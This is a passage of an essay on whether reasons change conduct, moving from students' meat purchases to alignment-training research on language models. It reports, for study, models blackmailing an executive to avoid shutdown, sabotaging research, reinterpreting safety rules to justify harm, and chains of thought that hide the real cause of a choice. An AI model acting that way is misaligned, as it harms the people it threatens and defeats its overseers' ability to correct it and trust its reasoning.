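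Social influence could also explain why students changed when ethics professors apparently don't. A student may leave class thinking that more of her classmates disapprove of meat than she had assumed, while a professor who knows the arguments against meat still has lunch with colleagues who eat it.

The figures from the second study suggest that students bought less meat only partly for the reason a rationalist would expect, which is that they had concluded eating it was wrong. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose by 17 percentage points. After the class, 20 percent of purchases by students who agreed contained meat, compared with 26 percent for students who didn't. If agreeing caused that whole difference, the change in opinion would have reduced the share of purchases containing meat by only about one percentage point (0.17 × 6), but it fell by about seven. By the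 same calculation, the change in opinion accounts for between two and three points of a nine-point fall for larger purchases.

This calculation is rough, because a student can become more convinced without moving from disagreement to agreement, and a few receipts are a poor record of someone's diet. But many students probably changed what they bought without changing their minds about whether eating meat is wrong. Some may already have thought it was wrong and decided to act on that belief, which a rationalist could still credit to the argument. Others may simply have found bacon less appealing after reading about pigs, as Haidt would expect.

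The foods people give up can also indicate whether they are following an argument. The talk at Occidental stressed that beef causes more greenhouse gas emissions than poultry or fish, so students who acted on that reason should have cut beef most. Over three years, beef purchases fell by 1.9 percentage points and poultry and fish purchases by 3.9, each a drop of about a tenth from what these students had been buying. Men cut back more on beef, but women, who had eaten less of it before the talk, reduced only poultry and fish. The estimate for beef is imprecise, but many students seem to have remembered that they should eat less meat without remembering why.

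A better experiment would vary only the argument. Researchers can't control what students hear outside class, but they could give every class the same facts, film and teacher. Some classes would get a strong argument and others a weak one, as in Paxton, Ungar and Greene's experiment with Julie and Mark. If the strong argument reduced meat purchases more, emotion and example couldn't explain the difference. To measure the influence of classmates, the researchers could have some students read the argument alone and others discuss it.

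Researchers could also compare arguments that recommend different meals. A student convinced by the climate argument should replace beef with chicken. A student convinced by the argument about suffering should be especially reluctant to eat chicken, because it takes many chickens to produce as much meat as one cow, and American chickens usually spend their whole lives on factory farms.

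## Does teaching an AI model principles and reasons change its behavior?

Developers of language models can run an experiment that is hard to run on students. They can train several copies of one model, each on different text, and then test all of them in the same situation. The copies are not exposed to classmates or other reading between training and testing, as students might be.

### Using principles to write the lessons

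Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early method of this kind in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests that people had written to provoke harmful answers. One request was for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers asked the model what was harmful about its answer, and it wrote that this kind of hacking invades someone's privacy and may be illegal. When they asked for a new answer, it advised against the hacking for those reasons. They repeated this several times per request, using a principle drawn at random each time from a list of about ten. They then fine-tuned a model on the requests and the last version of each answer.

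In a second phase, the new model wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a model chose the answer in each pair that better fit one of the principles. The researchers trained a scoring model on these choices and on people's choices of the more helpful answer, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. People who compared answers found the models trained this way less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human judgments of harm.

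The principles in Constitutional AI guide the preparation of the training material, but they aren't part of the text the final model learns from. The model is like a child whose parents consult a book she never sees. It may still encounter some of the reasons behind the principles, since the final answer about the wifi mentions the neighbor's privacy. Bai and colleagues wanted answers to include reasons because their earlier models had often dodged controversial questions instead of explaining a refusal.

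OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method in which a model learns safety rules themselves and practices applying them. The researchers first trained a model to reason and be helpful, without any safety training. They then gave it requests with the relevant rules and recorded its chains of thought and answers. Before fine-tuning the model on these records, they deleted the rules from the prompts, so the model had to learn to recall them. They finished with reinforcement learning, using a scoring model that could see the rules.

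In OpenAI's example, someone sends an encoded message asking how to take payments for a porn site without the police finding him. The model decodes the message, recalls that OpenAI's policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses. This resembles moral reasoning as rationalists describe it, because the model moves in steps from a consideration to a verdict, but the consideration is that the request is "disallowed". Kohlberg's interviewers would have asked a child who gave that answer what the rule was for before assigning the child a stage of moral development.

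OpenAI reports that its o1 model, trained this way, resisted tricks meant to get harmful answers better than its predecessor GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. In these tests, a user asks for something and the model can look for a rule that covers it. The tests don't show what the model would do if it came across a chance to do harm that nobody had asked about.

### Rules and explained values

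OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents about how their models should behave, but they rely on rules to different degrees. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order as root, system, developer, user and guideline, and record the latest update on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers can't override the hard rules at the top, such as the one against helping to build a bomb. Most of the rest are defaults. For example, a model shouldn't normally abuse a user, but it may if he asks for a roast. If someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without asking him to justify the business ethically.

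OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people rather than models, and it gives several reasons for putting so much in writing. Written rules are predictable, and people can criticize and revise them. OpenAI also argues that even a more intelligent model couldn't work out which tradeoffs to make where people disagree about values. It says that it wants to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own judgment.

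Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more weight on values and judgment, and on explaining them, than on rules. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) test this choice in *Model Spec Midtraining*. As they describe it, the idea is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic also uses the constitution directly as training material.

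The two documents differ in emphasis. The Model Spec also contains background values and guidance for weighing considerations, and OpenAI expects skills such as reasoning well about human values to matter more as models become more autonomous. Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should also explain how they get models to follow these documents and report how far they succeed.

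### Examples with and without reasons

In an agentic misalignment test, the model has to notice the moral problem for itself, which is the first of Rest's four parts of moral action. The model works as an agent with access to a company's email and a goal, such as serving American interests. It reads that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him or let the shutdown go ahead. One model wrote that using the affair was "an ethical gray area" and might count as blackmail, but that being shut down would end its ability to serve American interests.

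Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes chose blackmail in such tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the company's response in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools.

They first tried training on examples of good conduct. They generated thousands of scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it didn't. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses reduced its rate of harmful acts from 22 to 15 percent, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. This is a small improvement given that every example showed a model resisting a temptation very much like those in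 the tests.

The researchers then tried to get better responses to the same kind of scenario by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, much as OpenAI had deleted its rules. The new responses discussed ethics more, and training on the best set reduced harmful acts to about 3 percent.

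In the most successful dataset, the user faces a dilemma rather than the model. He describes a situation in which he could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model advises him. The table gives approximate results, with training text measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
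| Good conduct in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their comparison supports this, but it doesn't isolate the reasons. The instructions to be transparent and defer to people probably changed what the model did as well as how it explained itself. The plainer responses also contained some reasons. In one, a model that assesses damage to boats declines to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compares responses that contain a little ethical reasoning with responses that contain a lot, and the two sets also differ in other ways.

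A test of how the researchers made the advice dataset has a similar limitation. In the last step, a fresh copy of Claude read each answer next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of harmful acts was 19 percent, almost as high as with no extra training. So the quality of the answers matters a lot. But rewriting an answer can change its recommendation, tone and reasons together, and any of these could have made the difference.

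In the experiments with Sonnet 4, the copy trained on advice also did best on a broader set of tests for misaligned behavior. A model trained on staged temptations can learn to pass that kind of test without changing much elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged temptations, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had not trained on them.

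### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the behavior the model predicts from AI systems. They suspected that the model treats the text about Kyle and the shutdown as the opening of a drama and continues it like science fiction, with a machine that fights back. To counter this, they trained models on documents and stories before the usual fine-tuning. The documents looked like ordinary web pages, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and discussed Claude's constitution or described Claude acting on it. In the stories, AI characters behaved well, and a narrator described their thoughts and feelings. None of the stories focused on blackmail.

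A large set of documents combined with stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate is higher than in the table because these models had little general training in conversation and the test covered only blackmail. The researchers built up more than 300 million tokens of such text, about a hundred times the size of the advice dataset, and the rate was still falling as they added more.

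The documents that worked best either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might write about her country's constitution. The researchers asked for some documents to be neutral or critical. Kohlberg thought children learn little from preaching, so he would probably have approved of this request.

The documents taught the model what the constitution contains better than conversations did. Across Kutasov and colleagues' experimental models, those that recalled more of the constitution also tended to commit blackmail less. The researchers had worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, as children can learn a list of virtues, and this result makes that unlikely. However, a model trained on more of these documents would probably do better on both measures.

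### The same examples, different lessons

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether explanations can change what a model learns from examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, each on documents that gave a different reason for the same tastes in cheese. In the first copy's documents, the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie because it valued affordable things; in the second's, because it valued American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper art, transportation and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics.

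The same logic appears in Nichols's account of how children learn rules. A preference for cream cheese fits both values equally well, so no number of such conversations would be evidence for one over the other. A learner who already leans toward one value should still lean toward it afterwards, and the documents can create that initial leaning.

Li and colleagues call training on such documents model spec midtraining, because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They also used it to reduce agentic misalignment in two of Alibaba's Qwen models. They wrote a document on how an AI system should think about being replaced. It explained why fear of termination can distort judgment and why a good end doesn't justify every means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models on text discussing this document, then on conversations consistent with it. The table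 shows how often the models did something harmful in the tests.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with a chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then such conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row shows a later test of a version of deliberative alignment, in situations where nobody asks for anything harmful. This version helped Qwen3 a great deal and Qwen2.5 much less. But Li and colleagues used only the method's fine-tuning stage, without the reinforcement learning that OpenAI added, so the full method might have done better.

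The advantage of the documents also depends on how much fine-tuning follows. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. The documents made a large difference when there were few conversations. With 80,000, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, provided the conversations included a chain of thought. Both versions of the model were then close to zero on the test, so it may have become too easy to show a difference. But enough practice in applying principles may teach a model much of what it would have learned from reading about them.

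In another experiment, Li and colleagues wrote three documents around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one split them into many subrules and was as long as the explained version. After equal amounts of training, the models did better with either of the longer documents than with the rules alone. The results support Anthropic's belief that explaining values helps, but also the belief that more detailed rules help.

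Explanations had a clearer advantage in keeping models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify a harmful act, much as Haidt's lawyer searches the law for whatever helps his client. For Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation was 20 percent after training only on the rules, 12 percent with subrules, and 2 percent with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2, and 0 percent. This makes sense, because someone who knows only that a rule protects "the company's interests" can decide that blackmail serves those interests. That is harder if she also knows that the rule exists to keep her from acting on such arguments.

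### Results from other researchers

All these results on reasons and documents come from people working at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, and the company has an interest in showing that its approach works. Other groups have tried similar methods, with mixed success.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the two Qwen models that Li and colleagues had released. The rate of harmful acts was 3 percent for Qwen2.5, compared with 48 percent for the version trained only on conversations. For Qwen3, the rates were 11 and 14 percent. They also repeated the training on Qwen2.5 and got 6 percent with the documents and 44 percent without. The main result therefore replicates well for Qwen2.5, but the benefit for Qwen3 is only about three percentage points.

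The cheese experiment was less reliable. Baines and colleagues repeated it with six models and checked whether documents and conversations together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 50 percent of the time with neither, 60 percent with the documents alone and 52 percent with the conversations alone. If the effects add up, both together should produce 62 percent. A result of 75 percent would suggest the documents had changed what the model learned from the conversations.

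Baines and colleagues ran this check for both values in all six models and found a reliable extra effect in seven of the 12 cases, though one was only barely reliable. Their Llama model showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. In several models, the documents alone made the answers more pro-American, and the cheese training added nothing. They trained each version only once and couldn't reproduce every detail of the original experiment, but the effect seems to be small and to vary between models.

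Another experiment tested whether models would follow rules they had read about but never seen in fine-tuning. The models assigned crews to trading ships under an invented charter with seven rules, and the fine-tuning examples involved only five of them. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the other two rules 53 percent of the time if it had read documents about the charter, compared with 19 percent if it hadn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone applying them.

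This is a fair test of whether models act on rules they have read about, but it tells us little about whether reasons help, because the charter's rules are mostly arbitrary ways of choosing between crews. For example, if two crews have had equally few runs this year, the one that has waited longer goes first, and if they are still tied, the one with more deferrals does. Someone who understood that the charter aims at fairness still couldn't work out that order. Reasons should be more useful for a rule such as not blackmailing people, because anyone who knows why blackmail is wrong can see that other threats are wrong too.

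Google DeepMind had better results with its own model, Gemini 3 Flash. In June 2026, its interpretability team reported training the model on documents about good traits and on conversations that displayed them. The conversations improved the model's behavior in all four of the team's safety tests, including one for agentic misalignment, and the documents helped in most of them. But the team got no benefit from documents for weeks, and some early versions damaged the model's other abilities.

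The early versions of the model could often name the right traits when asked about important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team thinks one problem was starting from a short list of traits, which produced documents that forced traits into situations where they didn't belong. Kohlberg had made a similar complaint about the "bag of virtues". A fuller document that explained how to weigh the traits against one another, and when not to act on them, worked best. However, the team changed several things at once and never tested the explanations separately.

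The least encouraging results come from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), which reported an experiment with a model similar to o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behaved well, another on the same number about systems that behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The first copy did best on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but the three copies did about equally well on average in more realistic tests where they acted as agents.

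This contradicts Anthropic's results less than it may seem to. OpenAI's documents described invented AI systems, whereas many of Anthropic's discussed Claude and the values it should have. OpenAI also left out safety training, so there were no later examples to build on the documents. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents and conversations worked much better together than either did alone. In OpenAI's blackmail test, the copy trained on documents about good behavior behaved better than the one trained on documents about bad behavior.

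Still, the documents explained why the fictional systems had acted as they did, and further training removed most of the effect. In most of OpenAI's conversation tests, documents about bad behavior helped about as much as documents about good behavior. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may have made the topic more prominent. A similar control would be useful for Anthropic's stories. If stories in which the AI behaves badly for clearly stated reasons reduced blackmail just as much, the model wouldn't be learning from the characters' good reasons.

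### Did the models learn reasons or intuitions?

A rationalist can point out that the model practiced thinking about other people's dilemmas in the advice dataset and then behaved better in its own. Kohlberg would expect this of someone who has understood a principle. No one has shown a similar effect in ethics professors.

But the model could have learned a simple disposition to leave important decisions to people, rather than a principle. In one conversation from the dataset, the head of cybersecurity for a power grid asks how far automatic defenses should be able to act without human approval. The model declines to name a figure and says the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid. Training on thousands of such answers might teach a model to defer in this way, and a model that does so will let Kyle shut it down. The researchers had also begun by telling the model that generated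 the scenarios that they worried an AI system might take extreme action to advance its own interests. The advice therefore has similar moral content to the tests, though it looks very different from them.

Training a model on reasons can evidently improve its conduct even if nobody trains it to reason before acting. When Kutasov and colleagues generated the datasets that compared reasons with actions, they turned off Claude's extended thinking, a setting in which it writes a separate chain of thought before it answers. The ethical reasoning in those datasets is therefore the explanation the model gave to users, not a record of how it made up its mind. Li and colleagues found that training on documents and then on conversations without a chain of thought reduced harmful acts more than training on conversations with one.

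Hoffman thought that a parent's explanations eventually come to feel like the child's own ideas. If models learn similarly, the explanations in their training would produce something like the educated intuitions that Railton and Sauer describe. A model's first response would be better because of the reasons in its training, and the model wouldn't need to work through them again.

The experiments don't establish this either, because the models could still reason during the tests. After training on the advice dataset, one model wrote out five ways of responding to Kyle, considered the objections to each, and decided to accept the shutdown. This reads like reasoning toward a decision, but the experiments weren't designed to show whether such text produces the choice or only accompanies it. Researchers could learn more by giving the same trained models the same tests but making them act immediately.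 If the models behaved just as well, the training would have mainly changed their first responses.

Some of the other findings are hard to explain by reasons. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary training conversations about harmful requests and added descriptions of tools that the model had no use for. This gave the model no new moral reasons, but its behavior in the agentic misalignment tests improved faster. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned to behave well in text that looked like a conversation, and now also did so in text that looked like a job with tools. Hartshorne and May found a similar pattern in children who cheated on one test but were honest on another.

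A model's conduct can also depend on what it is called. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and it took that opportunity much more often when the scenario gave the AI another name than when it was called Claude. The reasons against sabotage don't depend on the AI's name, so a model persuaded by them should have behaved equally well under any name. The result makes more sense if safety training had taught the model how a character called Claude behaves. Kutasov and colleagues ran this test before they developed the new training, which might have reduced the difference.

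Some evidence suggests that the problem remained. After training models on the constitution, the researchers asked them about values using both "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The answers differed, even though the models were supposed to be Claude, and the researchers took this to mean that the models hadn't fully adopted the character. Adding high-quality examples of the assistant answering in line with the constitution didn't remove the difference, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

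## Do a model's stated moral reasons match and cause its choices?

If a model describes its values differently when a question uses "Claude" instead of "you", its answers may not predict what it will do. Some researchers have tested models' moral reasons by comparing them with the models' choices, and others by changing the reasoning to see whether the choice changes too.

A model's stated reasons can match its choice without causing it. Suppose a model writes that honesty matters and then truthfully reports a failed experiment. It might have reported the failure whatever it had written first. Reasoning can also cause a choice that contradicts the model's stated values. Suppose a second model writes the same thing about honesty, but when its experiment fails, it reasons that bad news would demoralize the team, and this leads it to hide the failure.

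### Kohlberg's stages in language models

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma. The prompts told the models to answer directly, to reason step by step first, or to answer as a moral philosopher. AI models then classified more than 600 of the responses by Kohlberg stage.

| Stage | Models' responses | People, by the researchers' estimate |
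|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The models gave Stage 5 or 6 answers in 86 percent of cases, and even the smallest model averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without having developed as people do.

The scores warrant some caution. Kohlberg gave up scoring Stage 6, yet the AI judges put almost a third of the responses there. The three judges gave similar averages, but all had training that rewards talk of rights and dignity, so they could share a bias. No human scorers checked their work. The human baseline comes partly from an online experiment that recorded which people participants thought a self-driving car should save, but not their reasons.

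The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how far the models diverge from that baseline. It reports a range of 0.20 to 0.76 in one place and values above 0.60 for every model in another. The pooled percentages in the table work out to about 0.36 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, about half the reported average of 0.71, though an average across models can be higher than the pooled figure.

The models scored similarly on every dilemma, with averages from 5.28 to 5.61. Kasat and colleagues infer that the models weren't really responding to the problems. But nearly every answer was at the top of the scale, so the scores had little room to vary. Consistency would also count in the models' favor under Kohlberg's theory, because he expected people at a given stage to reason in the same way about many problems.

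Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers placed at Stage 3 or 4. Kohlberg's stages classify only reasons, so it is hard to see how a choice can have a stage. A model might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because citizens should change unjust laws by democratic means. Someone at Stage 4 would make the same choice for a different reason, and neither would be incoherent. Across all the models, reasons and choices were strongly associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

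So the study offers little evidence that models' stated reasons don't match their choices. It does suggest that high-stage reasons come easily to a system trained on enormous amounts of moral argument, probably including many discussions of the Heinz dilemma. Haidt thought stage scores mostly reflect which justifications a community finds acceptable. That is debatable for children, but it describes these models rather well.

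### Do stated values predict choices?

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared models' general values with their choices in particular situations. They asked models to say whether they agreed with 56 values, such as equality and social power, in 132 settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. They also had the models choose between two actions for each value, one expressing it and one rejecting it. They measured the match with an F1 score, which is 1 when the two sets of answers agree perfectly. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.18.

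These scores make the gap look larger than it is. GPT-4o-mini's action contradicted its stated view in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15 percent. The F1 score makes the model look much worse, probably because the way the researchers coded the answers excludes from the score the many cases in which a model endorsed a value and also acted on it. Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. For example, choosing a family's health care provider and making sure everyone follows the recommendation is supposed to express social power, but a person who dislikes power over others could do this because she is worried about her father's heart.

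Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison in *Knowing But Not Doing*, but tested people as well as models. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, in which each option expressed a different value. Ten models and 47 Americans answered questions from this set and filled in a standard values questionnaire. The correlation between their questionnaire answers and their choices was only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

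People's stated values, like models', therefore match their choices only weakly. The difference between 0.32 and 0.41 means little, because each correlation covers only ten values and the models chose so similarly that they hardly count as ten separate cases. Individual people varied a great deal, but their average choices correlated with the models' at 0.99. This suggests that the choices depended partly on which option was good advice. For example, someone who values excitement may still tell a stranger in debt to keep his job.

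The size of the gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract and then choose in dilemmas where those values conflicted. When the models had to pick a side every time, the match between the two varied widely. The researchers then let the models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, and ranked the values using only the decisive answers. The match improved considerably, and for the largest Llama 3.1 model the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

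When the models could give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many of the correlations fell to zero or below. Some models chose so few actions that the researchers had little to rank. This isn't necessarily a fault in the models. A sensible person asked whether honesty matters more than kindness would probably say that it depends, and she shouldn't be judged inconsistent because a questionnaire made her choose.

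A forced choice can create a contradiction. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then had them fill in a blank about a nurse with "she" or "he". A model that had said yes to the first question had no neutral pronoun to choose.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. If stated values governed choices, this reminder should have made the model's choices match its ranking more closely. It helped a few models, but many became less consistent, including all the Claude models. A ranking of 16 values may be a poor guide to a particular case because it doesn't show how much of one value is worth giving up for another.

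### Acting against its own judgment

A better test compares a model's judgment with its action in the same situation. For *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 248 such situations with the help of AI models. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus if the wait is below 30, and the bonus covers three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. When it was separately given the same facts and put in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

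With a bonus or other incentive, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong in about 19 percent of the situations in which its actions were mixed or clearly contradicted its judgment, compared with 10 percent in versions without the incentive. This judgment-action gap is real, but the choice of situations makes it look more common than it is. Across a larger set of situations chosen without regard to any model's behavior, the incentive widened the gap by only about two percentage points.

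Of five small models, only OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a clear gap between judgment and action on the larger set. Tulu 3, which another organization trained from the same pretrained Llama model, showed none. So learning from text in which people act against their judgment doesn't necessarily make a model do the same.

The test also gave judgment an advantage over action, because the model reasoned before it judged but had to act by giving a single letter. The gap between judgment and action is therefore partly a gap between answering with and without reasoning first. The test leaves open what the model would do if it reasoned before acting.

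### Reasons before and after the choice

It is hard to know whether a person's reason came before or after their judgment. Models write their words in order, so researchers can choose whether the reasons or the judgment comes first. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. The models gave their reasons either before or after deciding. An AI judge classified the reasons as consequentialist (about outcomes) or deontological (about duties and rights).

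| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons (−1 all deontological, +1 all consequentialist) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Saved the larger group, where the groups differed in size | 79% | 64% |

The reasons in the last column are literally post-hoc, because the model wrote them after it chose. Samway and colleagues suggest that the models chose by patterns learned in training, such as associations with doctors or criminals, and then constructed a justification. This is close to Haidt's account of how people make moral judgments.

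Oddly, the models gave fewer reasons about outcomes when they saved more lives. This may be because the researchers counted the equal value of every life as a deontological reason and a doctor's future contribution to society as a consequentialist one. A model that saves five criminals instead of one doctor will naturally mention the equal value of lives, while a model that saves the doctor will mention the doctor's contribution. The reasons may therefore have changed partly because the choices did, in which case they would be reasonable explanations of different decisions.

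The rise from 64 to 79 percent is the more important result, because the same models faced the same dilemmas and only the order of reasoning and choice changed. Reasoning first apparently led them to different choices. Across models, reasons written beforehand also predicted choices better than reasons written afterwards. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation can't establish that particular reasons caused particular choices. A model that tends to save larger groups might also tend to write about equality.

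### Does the chain of thought report the real cause?

Researchers can plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with the dummy pill. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes the best-known results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that irrelevant features of the prompt influenced models' answers, and that the models rationalized those answers without mentioning the features. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. When these models relied on a hint about the answer, the rate at which they acknowledged it was often below 20 percent.

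Most people in the pill experiment did something similar. But an explanation that leaves out one cause can still be right about the others. A student who glances at a classmate's answer and then works through the problem may be influenced by both, even if she mentions only her own work.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether a model's decision can be detected before it writes anything. They studied whether two small reasoning models would use a software tool, which is not a moral choice. A simple statistical classifier could predict the choice very well from the network's internal activity just before the reasoning began. The decision it detected at that point matched the one it detected at the end more than 80 percent of the time.

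Reasoning can still matter when the choice can be predicted early. A teacher can predict how most of her pupils will answer an easy sum, but they still have to work it out. So the researchers also added a signal to the network that pushed it toward using a tool. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume. Without the signal, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With the signal, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that it had only the volume tool, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100.

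At its strongest, the signal changed between 21 and 79 percent of decisions against using a tool, depending on the model and the test. In nearly all the changed cases on which two AI judges agreed, the model had invented support for using the tool or dismissed an obvious obstacle. No other result on models so closely resembles human rationalization. An outside cause changes the choice, as hypnosis did in Haidt and Wheatley's experiment, and the model gives fluent reasons for it, as people did in the survey with reversed statements.

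In the survey, the answers came before the arguments, but Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the signal while the model was writing its reasoning. This difference matters because the signal could have distorted the reasoning first, and the bad reasoning could then have led to the bad choice.

Researchers can also alter a model's chain of thought directly, which they cannot do with a person's. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the chain of thought and tests whether the model's answer follows them. It concludes that the causal role of the reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. If so, a familiar moral dilemma may be a poor place to look for reasoning that affects the answer, since a model can probably answer it without working anything out.

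Deleting the reasoning is simpler but can mislead. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model deciding whether to intervene. Cutting its reasoning short changed many of its decisions, but filling the gap with neutral text of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the format the model was used to, rather than from losing the content. The first half of the original reasoning did pull decisions back toward what they would have been, so the content had a modest influence.

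There is some evidence that models use the considerations they list in moral tasks. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason in four steps. The dominant ethical theory changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 percent of the time, for example from duty to consequences. The models could have been collecting arguments for a predetermined answer, or just following instructions, since the third step asked for several perspectives.

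But in a related experiment, models agreed with the expected answers 61 percent of the time when they reasoned in steps and could draw on any theory, compared with 53 or 54 percent when they answered freely or had to keep to one theory. If the models had chosen their verdicts first and used the theories only to justify them, restricting the theories shouldn't have mattered.

### What does reasoning do to conduct?

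If reasoning can change a model's choices, it could make them worse. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested this with a public goods game. Suppose each of four players starts with 100 points and can keep them or contribute them to a common fund, which doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among all four. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of her own 100 points, so she does better by keeping them whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200 points.

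GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 percent when it reasoned through 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also reduced contributions sharply. The researchers then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies.

| Models compared | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
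| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99% | 93% |

The selfish choices also left the models with fewer points. Over ten rounds, players in groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 in groups of four o1 models. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that in a version of the game with penalties, reasoning models kept their money much more often than traditional models, which hardly ever did.

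Most of the pairs in the table differ in more than whether they reason. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, for example, are different models. The comparison for Claude is cleaner, and there reasoning lowered contributions by only six percentage points. The 15-step experiment used only GPT-4o, but GPT-4o also wrote the list of steps. In one five-step example, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A model that follows this instruction will keep its points. GPT-4o may also have treated the game as an exercise from an economics course, where the expected answer is the one that earns the player the most. All these models are now old, and newer ones may play differently.

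Li and Shirado compare their results with a disputed finding that people who decide quickly contribute more than people who take their time. Whether or not that finding is correct, the reasoning in their own study came before the choice and changed it, so it was not a rationalization of a choice already made.

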